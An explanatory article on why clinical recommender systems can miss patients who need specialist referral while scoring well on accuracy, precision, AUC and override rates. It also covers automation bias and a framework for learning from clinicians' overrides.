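# Under-referral by clinical recommender systems that look accurate on standard measures

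## What does it mean for a clinical recommender to under-refer?

A clinical recommender is software that proposes actions for a particular patient, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or making a referral to a cardiologist. Clinicians mostly know it as clinical decision support. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the traditional design, in which a program matches a patient's characteristics against a computerized base of medical knowledge and shows the result to a clinician, who decides what to do. Computer versions go back to the 1970s. In *New Performance Measurement Framework for Realizing Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Dullabh, Zott and colleagues (2025) also include tools that patients and their caregivers use directly.

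One action a clinical recommender can propose is referral, which means sending the patient to a specialist or to more urgent care. A recommender under-refers when it fails to propose referral for patients who need it by a stated standard. On the screen, a missed referral looks the same as a correct decision not to refer.

### From the patient's record to the outcome

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a 67-year-old primary care patient to describe a recommender that learns from clinicians' responses. The patient's heart failure has already caused symptoms (stage C, on a scale from A to D). Most of the steps in the example are also found in simpler systems.

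The software first reads laboratory values, diagnoses, current drugs and perhaps free-text notes. It can't use information that nobody entered, such as a patient's remark about skipping tablets. It then scores the candidate actions. Here they might include referring the patient to cardiology and starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that cuts the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. Singh and colleagues score each action by its estimated clinical and economic value in the setting where the clinician works, while other systems use a probability.

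*A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral* (Ip, Prahalad and colleagues, 2022) uses a very simple version of the arithmetic. Its program proposes tests for children whom a doctor has already referred to a hormone specialist, so it doesn't decide who is referred. If N(A) past patients had some finding A, and N(AB) of them went on to have test B, then test B scores N(AB) / N(A) for a new patient with that finding. The program combines these counts, with weights, across everything in the child's recent record.

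After scoring the candidates, a system may show every one above a threshold, or only the few that score highest. The candidates it shows are its surfaced recommendations. A suppressed recommendation is one that the system scored, or used to make, but does not show. Ip and colleagues evaluated the top four, because four was the average number of orders at a first visit. For amenorrhea (absent periods), two hormone tests came fifth and sixth, with scores of 24% and 17%. All 12 endocrinologists who answered a survey thought the fifth test was appropriate, and 11 of them thought the sixth was. The tests scored low because specialists had seldom ordered them for such patients, not because they were inappropriate.

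The clinician sees the candidates above the cut and accepts, changes or rejects them. Changes and rejections are both called overrides. In the example from Singh and colleagues, the system recommends the SGLT2 inhibitor, and the clinician overrides it and refers to cardiology. The outcome comes later, such as a blood pressure at 30 days or a hospital admission within 90. Singh and colleagues propose a record of each exchange that holds the patient's state, the recommendation shown, the response, the action taken, the clinician, the payment arrangement and the outcome. It has no field for candidates below the cut, so a referral that never reached the screen has no recorded response.

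### Rules, records, responses and language

The oldest recommenders use fixed rules that trigger an alert when a condition holds. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*, a systematic review, lists a small American trial by Gupta from 2013 that tried this for referral in 89 patients whose left ventricle pumped out 35% or less of its blood with each beat. Clinicians saw a reminder in the record that the patient might qualify for an implantable defibrillator, and the trial counted referrals. It is easy to tell from such a rule which patients it will miss, such as one at 36% or one whose percentage nobody has measured.

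A model trained on records takes its criteria from past patients instead. Zhang, Golbus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing heart failure treatment decisions*, built models of this sort to predict eligibility for advanced heart failure therapies. Machine-learning alerts can change where patients end up. In the ALERT trial, which *To Refer or Defer* discusses, they led to more valve interventions or specialist team evaluations within 90 days than usual care did, for patients with two kinds of valve disease. (The win ratio, which compares pairs of patients from the two arms, was 1.27; above 1 favors the alerts.)

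Developers often add a human check to such models. *Multistage machine learning model for automated referral triage in pain medicine* describes a design that picks the option with the highest predicted probability for each incoming referral and flags the case for staff when the probabilities are very close. Staff review every recommendation in the initial phase. If the clinic later relied on the flags alone, staff would miss confident errors, because the probabilities would not be close enough to trigger a flag.

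Some recommenders keep learning from how clinicians respond to their output. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a general move from all-or-nothing rules toward alerts that depend partly on earlier overrides. The system that Singh and colleagues describe would re-estimate clinicians' skill every week and the value of each action every month. Their framework grew out of a live deployment, but they have yet to report tests of its predictions, and for referral it is still only a design. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, did implement a learned filter for shingles vaccination alerts. It was meant to remove low-value alerts, since clinicians who get too many stop responding.

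Language models can work from a clinician's free-text notes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o in a randomized trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities. The model read the notes during the consultation and returned a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns. Clinicians could accept, modify or disregard the advice, and they still decided whether to refer. Treatment failure within 14 days, a composite that included delayed or missed referral, occurred in 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

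In *CPGPrompt* (2026), a language model applies written guidelines. On test cases from three of them, it missed nobody who needed referral, but it was much worse at choosing the right pathway. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall (defined below) and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 for deciding whether to refer and from 0.44 to 0.77 for deciding where. Other language models are used only after the decision to refer. The chatbot in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* takes a patient's history and writes a report for the specialist. All 2,069 patients in its trial were already going to see a specialist, so the trial could not have exposed under-referral.

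### Who needs referral

The standard for who needs a referral has to come from outside the recommender, such as from a guideline, an expert's judgment, or an outcome. Otherwise the system's own output would define who needed a referral, and the system could never under-refer.

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, sets referral times for suspected heart failure by the level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain. A patient with a level above 2,000 nanograms per liter should have a specialist assessment and a heart ultrasound within two weeks, and a patient with a level between 400 and 2,000 should have them within six weeks. A recommender that proposes no referral for a patient with a level of 900 has under-referred by this standard. Proposing the six-week route for a patient with a level of 2,600 is under-triage, which means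 recommending referral at too low an urgency.

A patient can also need several referrals at once. Nearly 80% of the cases in *Dental-TriageBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, involved at least two areas of dental care. The models proposed narrower sets of referrals than human dentists did. If the software refers a patient to only one of two necessary specialists, the omission shows up only when referrals are counted by specialty, rather than by whether the patient was referred at all.

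The 67-year-old's case is harder to judge than it first seems because two standards for referral can conflict. Singh and colleagues treat starting the drug in primary care as the right action and the cardiology referral as a source of delay. NICE assigns the care of newly diagnosed, recently worsened and advanced heart failure to a specialist team, with primary care taking over routine management once the condition is stable. If this patient was diagnosed a week ago, a screen that proposes only the drug is correct by Singh and colleagues' standard but under-refers by NICE's.

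A patient's need for referral can also change over time. *Identifying and overcoming barriers to referral in advanced heart failure* (Baudry, Crespo‐Leiro and colleagues, 2025) lists warning signs that should prompt referral to an advanced heart failure center, including more than one admission in 12 months and persistently low blood pressure. A patient who is rightly treated in primary care in spring may show those signs by winter. If a recommender still proposes only dose changes at that point, it is under-referring.

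### Other reasons a patient never reaches the specialist

Under-referral describes the system's output, not what the clinician does next, so a count of patients who did not see a specialist mixes it with several other things. For example, a clinician may override a referral that the system showed, which leaves evidence. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerns blood pressure in kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and chose a reason from a list, most often that they would repeat the measurement. The count also misses some under-referrals. If the system proposes nothing and the clinician refers the patient anyway, the patient gets the right care, but the system has still under-referred.

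Patients may also not turn up. *Cardiac Rehabilitation in Heart Failure* attributes the low use of rehabilitation programs to losses at every stage. Fewer than one in three eligible patients get a referral after a hospital stay, and many who do never attend a first session. A recommender could be responsible for the missing referrals but hardly for the missed sessions. Some patients do not even know they have a referral, as was true of 41% of the British cardiology patients in a study by Bodek and colleagues, cited in *Defining a theoretical framework for a quality referral*.

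Clinicians are sometimes right not to refer a patient. *To Refer or Defer* argues that the low referral rate for severe leakage of the tricuspid valve may partly reflect sound judgment. Records seldom show whether a decision not to refer was sound. In *Action on elevated natriuretic peptide in primary care*, doctors referred nearly half of the patients with raised natriuretic peptide, a marker of heart strain, for an ultrasound. Of those they did not refer, 27 already had a cardiologist's diagnosis of heart failure, and the researchers could not tell whether doctor and patient had made the decision together. A model trained on such records would have only the label "not referred", without the reason.

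Open rationing differs from under-referral. *What services are currently provided to people with heart failure*, a review of British care for patients whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly, lists commissioning restrictions among the possible reasons for uneven access to specialists. If a recommender reports that a patient meets the guideline but the local service will not take them, it has recorded the need, and the shortage is visible as a policy decision. If it has instead learned to give such patients low scores because the service always turned them away, the shortage looks like an absence of need, and by the clinical standard the system under-refers.

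### Four results and five fractions

Once a standard has fixed who needs referral, every patient falls into one of four groups.

| | Patient needs referral | Patient does not need referral |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends it | True positive (TP): needed and recommended | False positive (FP): recommended but unnecessary |
| System does not recommend it | False negative (FN): needed and missed | True negative (TN): rightly left out |

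The usual accuracy measures are fractions built from these four counts:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients needing referral for whom the system recommends it: TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity is the share of patients not needing referral for whom the system recommends none: TN / (TN + FP).
- Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of recommended referrals that patients needed: TP / (TP + FP).
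- Negative predictive value is the share of patients without a recommended referral who did not need one: TN / (TN + FN).
- Prevalence is the share of all patients who need referral: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

Under-referrals are false negatives, and their rate among patients who need referral is one minus sensitivity. Positive predictive value does not count false negatives, so a clinic can calculate it by following up the referrals the system proposed without learning anything about the patients it left out. Ip and colleagues had the specialists' actual orders for comparison, so they could report both a precision (positive predictive value) of 48% and a recall (sensitivity) of 39% for their four proposed tests.

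### Why a missed referral is harder to see

A specialist who sees an unnecessarily referred patient can say that the referral was unnecessary. *CPGPrompt* makes the same argument about harm, that a patient wrongly referred is still evaluated by a clinician who can correct the mistake, while a patient wrongly declared healthy may get no treatment at all. A patient the software fails to refer goes home, and nobody is expecting to see them. If an emergency admission follows months later, it is recorded as worsening heart failure, which is common. To link the admission to the missed referral, someone would have to check how the system scored the patient on a day when it displayed no recommendation.

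The gap can be long even in ordinary care without a recommender. *Primary Care Signals and Diagnostic Pathways Before Incident Heart Failure* cites a study by Hayhoe and colleagues in which the median time from the first recorded symptom suggestive of heart failure was 236 days to referral and 972 days to diagnosis, though that symptom may have had another cause. Lawson and colleagues followed 80,824 patients who had signs of heart failure before they were diagnosed. In the six months before diagnosis, 52.3% had no marker test, ultrasound or specialist referral on record. The researchers could count these patients only because they were eventually diagnosed.

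Reviews of a system's output can also miss under-referral. In the Kenyan trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs with red alerts for safety and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe. A case where the model failed to flag a needed referral would more likely have had a green signal, which would have left it out of that sample. The 14-day outcome included missed referrals, but it pooled them with return visits, prescribing errors and deaths.

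Finding such patients takes a deliberate search. Baudry and colleagues cite one, the SEE-HF study, which screened people who already had an implanted defibrillator or resynchronization device. Specialists had therefore already seen these people, yet 26% of those who went on to a detailed evaluation were eligible for a heart transplant or an implanted pump.

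## How can the standard measures look good while patients are missed?

In an invented example, a clinical recommender screens 10,000 primary care patients, of whom 200 need a specialist by an outside standard. It recommends referral for 100 patients, of whom 90 need it (true positives) and 10 don't (false positives). It misses 110 patients who need a specialist (false negatives) and correctly leaves 9,790 unreferred (true negatives). Clinicians reject 8 of the 100 recommendations.

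| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all patients classified correctly) | (90 + 9,790) / 10,000 | 98.8% |
| Specificity | 9,790 / 9,800 | 99.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Negative predictive value | 9,790 / 9,900 | 98.9% |
| Override rate | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 90 / 200 | 45% |

Only the last row looks bad. The software missed 110 patients who needed a specialist, which is more than it found.

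Accuracy counts those 110 as errors, but it divides them by 10,000, so they lower accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. A program that never recommended referral would miss all 200 patients and still have 98% accuracy and a 98% negative predictive value. Specificity and positive predictive value leave out the 110.

Some of these figures improve as the software misses more people. Suppose the developers raise the threshold so that it shows only 50 referrals, of which 49 are needed and clinicians reject one. Positive predictive value rises from 90% to 98%, and the override rate falls from 8% to 2%. Accuracy falls by about 0.3 points, but sensitivity drops to 24.5% and the number of missed patients rises from 110 to 151. A manager who watched only positive predictive value and overrides would conclude that the change had helped.

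### Consistency, overrides and convergence

Singh and colleagues argue that a recommender that learns from clinicians' responses can fail a clinically important group even when it is internally consistent, clinicians seldom override it, and its training has converged. All three are conventional signs that a system is working well. They report no measurements of such a failure, but readers can check the reasoning by looking at which patients enter each calculation.

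Internal consistency can mean that the model agrees with the feedback it learned from. The cohort has 100 pieces of feedback about referral, one for each recommendation shown on a screen, and none for the 110 missed patients. A model that always predicts acceptance agrees with 92 of the 100.

It can also mean that similar patients get similar scores. This version does include the 110, but it counts them in the software's favor. A model that gives a low score to every patient whose breathlessness has been put down to lung disease is consistent, even though it gets that group wrong.

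The override rate is calculated from the narrowest set of events. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) defines it for the Mayo Clinic's hospitals as the share of alerts presented to users that they did not accept or acknowledge. The hospitals' record system generated about 51 million alert events in six months of 2023, and 92.7% of them came from passive or undisplayed alerts. The override analysis covered only alerts that interrupted someone.

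The override rate also doesn't depend on which recommendations clinicians reject. If they reject 8 of the 10 unnecessary referrals, they have done well, and the override rate is 8%. The rate is the same if they reject 8 of the 90 necessary ones, which leaves another 8 patients without a referral they need.

*KnowBench* (2026) proposes a related measure for software that drafts clinical notes, based on how much of the draft clinicians keep. Its developer's own system scored 97.99%. The paper concedes that "acceptance is not correctness" and that clinicians may have kept template text they never meant to edit. The study also measured only clinicians who had adopted the system and kept using it. Still, every draft in the study reached the record, so the software could not raise its score by withholding weak drafts, as a referral recommender can by withholding weak recommendations.

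Developers measure convergence by comparing the model before and after a round of retraining. They might check how far its parameters moved, or how many patients got a different recommendation. Suppose the retrained software keeps 99 of its 100 referrals and swaps one patient for another. Only 2 of 10,000 patients have a changed result, so the model looks settled. The 110 were below the cut both before and after retraining, which makes the model look even more stable.

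Singh and colleagues acknowledge that training on clinicians' responses alone could settle on any internally consistent solution, including one that reflects a bias the clinicians share. Their safeguard is to test the converged model against patient outcomes and reject it if the actions it recommends are associated with worse outcomes. This test is separate from the three measures and requires outcome data, which they warn can be missing because patients change insurers, get care elsewhere or decline in ways that nobody records.

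### The area under the curve

Developers often summarize a model's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who needs referral scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

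Unlike the override rate, the AUC does use the 110 missed patients, provided that someone has established that they needed referral. But it measures only the order of the scores, and a clinic works with a particular cut. The cohort contains 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 pairs of one patient who needs referral and one who doesn't. Consider two ways in which the 110 might have scored:

- They all sit just below the cut, ahead of every true negative. Each of them loses only to the 10 false positives, and the AUC is at least 0.998.
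- They are scattered at random among the 9,900 patients without a recommendation. Each then outranks about half of the true negatives, and the AUC is about 0.72 (if the 10 false positives are mixed at random among the 90 true positives).

In both cases the clinicians see the same 100 referrals and the software misses the same 110 people. The AUC does help in choosing a remedy. In the first case a slightly lower cutoff would find the missing patients with very few unnecessary referrals, while in the second it would mostly add people who don't need a specialist.

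Pooled sensitivity can also hide poor performance in a subgroup. Suppose that 40 of the 200 patients have one form of heart failure, and that the model catches 4 of them and 86 of the other 160. Sensitivity is 10% in the subgroup and 54% outside it, but the pooled figure is still 45%. The 36 missed patients in the subgroup lower accuracy by 0.36 percentage points.

The AUC averages in the same way. If the model ranks the 160 above patients who don't need referral with probability 0.95, and the 40 with probability 0.60, the pooled AUC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. The model is not much better than chance for the 40, yet most readers would consider 0.88 a good result. Dullabh and colleagues recommend breaking down results, for example patient satisfaction, by characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and education. For missed referrals, evaluators should break down sensitivity, and they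 should include clinical groups as well.

Sometimes a model that misses patients also has a low AUC. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative review, describes a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospitalizations, they found an AUC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%. They could calculate both only because they had determined who had sepsis without relying on the model's alerts. If developers instead treat past referrals as the truth, a patient who needed a referral but never got one is labeled as not needing one, and giving that patient a low score raises the AUC.

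### What studies of overrides have found

Most research on overrides concerns drug safety alerts, which appear while a clinician is prescribing. This research applies only indirectly to referral, but it shows that a single override rate can cover many different situations.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then went through patients' charts and judged whether each override had been appropriate, using criteria based on guidelines and earlier research. Reviewers of the same cases usually agreed with each other. Their verdicts varied enormously by type of alert:

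| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate, lowest to highest study |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug for an older patient | 14% to 57% |
| Drug or dose in kidney disease | 12% to 88% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0% to 84% |

(These ranges come from the review's list of individual studies. Its abstract gives different limits for allergy, kidney and interaction alerts.)

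A high override rate may mean that the alerts are poor, as seems mostly true of duplicate-drug alerts, or that clinicians are dismissing warnings they should heed. Even heavy overriders are often right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden drug interaction alerts from the 62 primary care providers who overrode most often, and found that 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate. Of the other 158 overrides, 34 put the patient at increased risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

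Inappropriate overrides are associated with more harm. In one intensive care study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, there were 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The odds of an event were about six times as high (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71), and patients stayed in intensive care about two days longer. The study was observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. For dose alerts, a separate study found 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

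All of these counts include only alerts that fired. A reviewer can judge whether a doctor was right to dismiss an alert, but the sample contains no patients for whom an alert should have fired and didn't. Reviewers who applied the same method to the cohort would check the 8 rejected referrals and might find that clinicians were wrong about 3 of them, but they would not see the charts of any of the 110.

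The rate also depends on what counts as an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* includes cases in which a doctor changed the order and then re-entered the identical prescription within 48 hours. Many doctors who had apparently accepted the alert did this. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the blood pressure study, clinicians postponed another 14.6% of alerts to the next visit, and counting those as overrides raises the rate from 60% to 74%.

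Two studies from Saudi Arabia found very different override rates. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two hospitals, found that clinicians overrode 95% of alerts. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* analyzed 46,212 alerts and found override rates between 22% and 29%, depending on the type of visit. The percentages alone don't show whether the lower rates came from better alerts, a different mix of alerts, or doctors accepting alerts without reading them.

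### Accepting by habit

In the cohort, clinicians who examined every recommendation and rejected exactly the 10 unnecessary referrals would have an override rate of 10%. Clinicians who accepted every recommendation without looking would have a rate of zero, so they would do better if the goal were a low override rate.

Singh and colleagues describe an invented early-career clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations, so the clinician's agreement carries almost no information. Sánchez notes that a disagreement rate near zero can also have harmless causes, such as an accurate model, a simple mix of cases or a well-chosen alert threshold. It may also occur because the workflow gives clinicians no chance to disagree.

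Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of one's own checking. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read images alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Training may not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those who got unaltered advice.

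In under-referral, the system proposes nothing, so the clinician has nothing to accept. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested a situation close to this. It gave 120 senior medical students a series of simulated prescribing tasks, each with one dangerous drug on the list. With no decision support, the students missed the danger in 49.1% of the tasks. With software that flagged it correctly, they missed it in 8.3%. When the software failed to flag it, they missed it in 77.8%, considerably more often than with no software. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference. However, the faulty software also raised a false alarm about a safe drug, which may have drawn attention away from the dangerous one.

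Results are similar in breast screening. Sánchez reports a study in which 10 readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye tracking also showed that they looked at those images less closely. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract, concludes that developers should account for this effect when they set thresholds.

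Such a habit could easily form. Of the 9,900 patients in the cohort whom the software did not recommend referring, one in 90 needs a referral. A clinician who carefully rechecked all of them would confirm the software's judgment 89 times out of 90, and most clinicians have other work to do.

Other evidence suggests that clinicians are less easily swayed by AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice, while in 29 others they corrected a mistake because of right advice. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the share among wrong suggestions alone would be higher. In the trial of *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, an analysis did not reliably distinguish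 the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from those of doctors who hadn't, which is evidence against doctors copying the report wholesale.

The experiments with the largest effects used far more errors than a working system would make, and no real patients were affected in the mammography and prescribing studies. These experiments show that wrong or missing advice can mislead clinicians, but not how often this happens in a clinic. That it can happen at all makes a low override rate ambiguous. A high rate is also ambiguous, since *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that overriding becomes automatic too after enough false alarms.

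### What the measures are good for

Override rates are useful for finding needless alerts. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One of them prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, and they overrode it 98% of the time. An expert panel found that it relied on old diagnoses in the patient's problem list, such as depression, rather than on the reason for admission. Another alert, about infection precautions, became a problem in April 2023, around the time the hospitals ended universal masking. Its logic had no error and nobody had changed it, so a review of the software alone would have missed the problem. Removing needless alerts also reduces alert fatigue, which is a real drawback of showing more recommendations.

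Override rates are more informative when analysts split them by clinicians' role and experience. Singh and colleagues imagine a heart failure recommendation that experienced internists override 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. A pooled rate of 55% would suggest a mediocre recommendation, but if the experienced internists are right, the split suggests that the recommendation is sound and that many clinicians don't feel able to carry it out.

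Measured differences by seniority can be much smaller. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covered 102,887 alerts in a Korean emergency department. Residents overrode 64.2% of their alerts, fellows 61.1% and faculty 55.9%. The overall rate of 63.8% was close to the residents' rate because they received nine in ten of the alerts. Clinicians also overrode alerts more often for the least severe patients (68.6%) than for the most severe (57.1%).

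Other ways of dividing the data can matter more. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of the warnings, while family and internal medicine clinicians overrode 52%. But 845 of the 882 overrides were for patients who had already used such a drug. The override rate was about 4% for patients who had not. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore have been about repeat prescriptions.

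Clinicians' reasons for overriding recommendations are also useful. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into six groups: the recommendation doesn't apply to the patient, it comes at a bad moment, the evidence is weak, the clinician or patient worries about the health outcome, the recommendation conflicts with the patient's wishes, or it isn't practical. A clinician who rejects a cardiology referral because the nearest clinic is three hours away isn't disputing that the patient needs it. But the reasons are often missing. In the two Saudi hospitals with the 95% override rate, 37.7% of alerts had no documented reason.

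All 8 overrides in the cohort came from the 100 patients whom the software proposed to refer, so dividing them by seniority, specialty or reason can't reveal a missed referral. An override can do that only if the software recommended something else and the clinician referred the patient instead, as in Singh and colleagues' example of the 67-year-old. The clinician would have to notice the need without a prompt. If clinicians did so for 30 of the 110 missed patients, the clinic would have a record of 30 referrals that the software never proposed, and someone could investigate why. The records of the other 80 patients would show neither a proposed referral nor an actual one.

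## How can a system that learns from clinicians stop recommending referral?

Software that retrains on clinicians' responses can drop a recommendation for a bad reason, and it then gets no responses that might bring the recommendation back. Singh and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Clinicians may reject a treatment because they don't feel able to carry it out, so the software learns to recommend referral instead. Or clinicians may habitually refer too few patients, so the software learns to stop recommending referral.

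Their paper is conceptual, and its ideas have yet to be tested. It comes from a company, Altitude, and draws on work on a single platform in clinics whose contracts pay for patients' outcomes. They write that in the early work there, some recommendations gradually disappeared because the clinicians who overrode them lacked the skills to carry them out. They give no counts, and their example of referrals disappearing is hypothetical.

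### Rejections as training data

Chatbot developers often use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and a model learns to predict which they will prefer. Singh and colleagues treat an override as the same kind of comparison. The clinician who refers the 67-year-old to cardiology has chosen referral over the SGLT2 inhibitor for that patient.

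An override can carry more information than a choice between two chatbot answers, because the clinician supplies the alternative, which may be something the software would never have proposed. Changes to a recommendation are even more informative. A clinician who prescribes the recommended drug at half the dose has shown that the recommendation was nearly right but the dose was too high.

But clinicians also reject recommendations for reasons that have nothing to do with whether they are right. The framework sorts overrides by cause, and each cause calls for a different correction:

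| Cause | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has stopped taking a drug, and the record doesn't show it | The software's description of the patient |
| Judgment | An experienced internist rejects the SGLT2 inhibitor because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The value of the recommendation |
| Workflow | The visit is too short for counseling, so the clinician puts it off for a week | Nothing |
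| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the drug | The software's description of the organization |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to avoid risk | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the cause. It can use the action the clinician took instead, the clinician's earlier overrides, what skilled colleagues do with the same recommendation, and any reason the clinician selected from a menu. Singh and colleagues expect the result to be a set of probabilities, since many overrides have more than one plausible cause.

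### The acceptance formula

The framework extends the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into scores. The probability that a clinician accepts a recommendation is

P(accept) = σ(β(κ) × [R(s, r, c) − R(s, a₀, c)])

where:

- s is the patient's state, such as diagnoses and laboratory values.
- r is the recommendation, and a₀ is the default action without it.
- c is the organization's context, above all how it gets paid.
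- R(s, a, c) is the true value of taking action a for a patient in state s under context c. The software has only an estimate of it.
- κ (kappa) is the clinician's capability in the relevant area of medicine, from 0 to 1. It can change over time.
- β(κ) sets how closely the clinician's responses follow the true values.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.

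When a clinician rejects r and takes another action a′, the same formula, with a′ in place of r and r in place of a₀, gives the probability that the clinician prefers a′.

Capability enters through

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

Both constants are positive. Because of β₀, even the least capable clinician has some influence, and β₁ sets how much influence capability adds. Singh and colleagues don't give values for them. If β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 2, for example, a clinician with a κ of 0.9 has a β of 2.8, and one with a κ of 0.2 has a β of 1.4. If a recommendation is better than the default by one unit of value, the more capable clinician accepts it 94% of the time and the less capable one 80%. If it is worse by one unit, they accept it 6% and 20% of the time, respectively.

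### Estimating value and capability together

At the start the software knows neither the true values nor anyone's capability. It estimates them with two models, a reward model for R and a capability model for κ, and updates them in turn:

1. Holding the reward model fixed, it checks how well the model predicts each clinician's responses. Clinicians whose responses it predicts well get a high κ.
2. Holding every κ fixed, it adjusts the reward model to fit the responses. It does so by maximizing the sum of β(κ) × log P(response) over all of them, so a response with a weight of 2.8 counts twice as much as one with a weight of 1.4.
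3. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

A new platform has no responses to learn from, so for the first four to eight weeks it would base its recommendations on guidelines and weight all overrides equally. It would set rough starting values of κ using credentials, specialty and years of experience.

The method needs clinicians who differ in capability. If they were all alike, the software couldn't distinguish a bad recommendation from a good one that is hard to carry out. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown the estimates would settle once the software is inferring the causes of overrides too.

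A more basic weakness is that κ measures agreement with the current reward model. If the model is wrong about some group of patients and one clinician is right, the model predicts that clinician's responses poorly, so the clinician gets a low κ and counts for less in the next round. This circularity is why they test against patient outcomes.

### Suppression bias

Suppression bias is the loss of a correct recommendation because too many clinicians lack the skill to carry it out. In one example, the SGLT2 inhibitor is the right choice and cardiology referral is inferior, but 35 of 50 clinicians reject the drug because they have little experience with heart failure (their κ is about 0.2). If the software counts all responses equally, it learns that referral is better and stops recommending the drug, which leads to too many referrals.

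Weighting by capability is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does depends on the constants. With weights of 2.8 and 1.4, the 30% of clinicians who accept the drug contribute 0.3 × 2.8 = 0.84, and the 70% who reject it contribute 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98. Weighted acceptance rises from 30% to 46%, so the rejections still win. If the skilled clinicians have a κ of 0.9, they outvote the others only when β₁ is a little more than three times β₀. (The paper's notation leaves open whether β also stays inside the acceptance formula when the software fits the reward model. If it does, skilled clinicians have more influence, and the drug wins even with these constants.)

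The example also fits the acceptance formula poorly. In the formula, low capability only makes responses noisier. However low κ is, a clinician still accepts a better recommendation more than half the time, so low capability alone can't explain why 70% reject one. Nurse practitioners who avoid a drug they have never prescribed all lean toward referral, and the formula has no term for that shared preference.

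### When referral is the right choice

Singh and colleagues call the other failure the no-self-correction problem. They imagine an organization that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiology. The clinicians override referral recommendations, so the software lowers the value it assigns to referral and recommends it less often. Eventually it no longer flags the small group of patients who still need a cardiologist.

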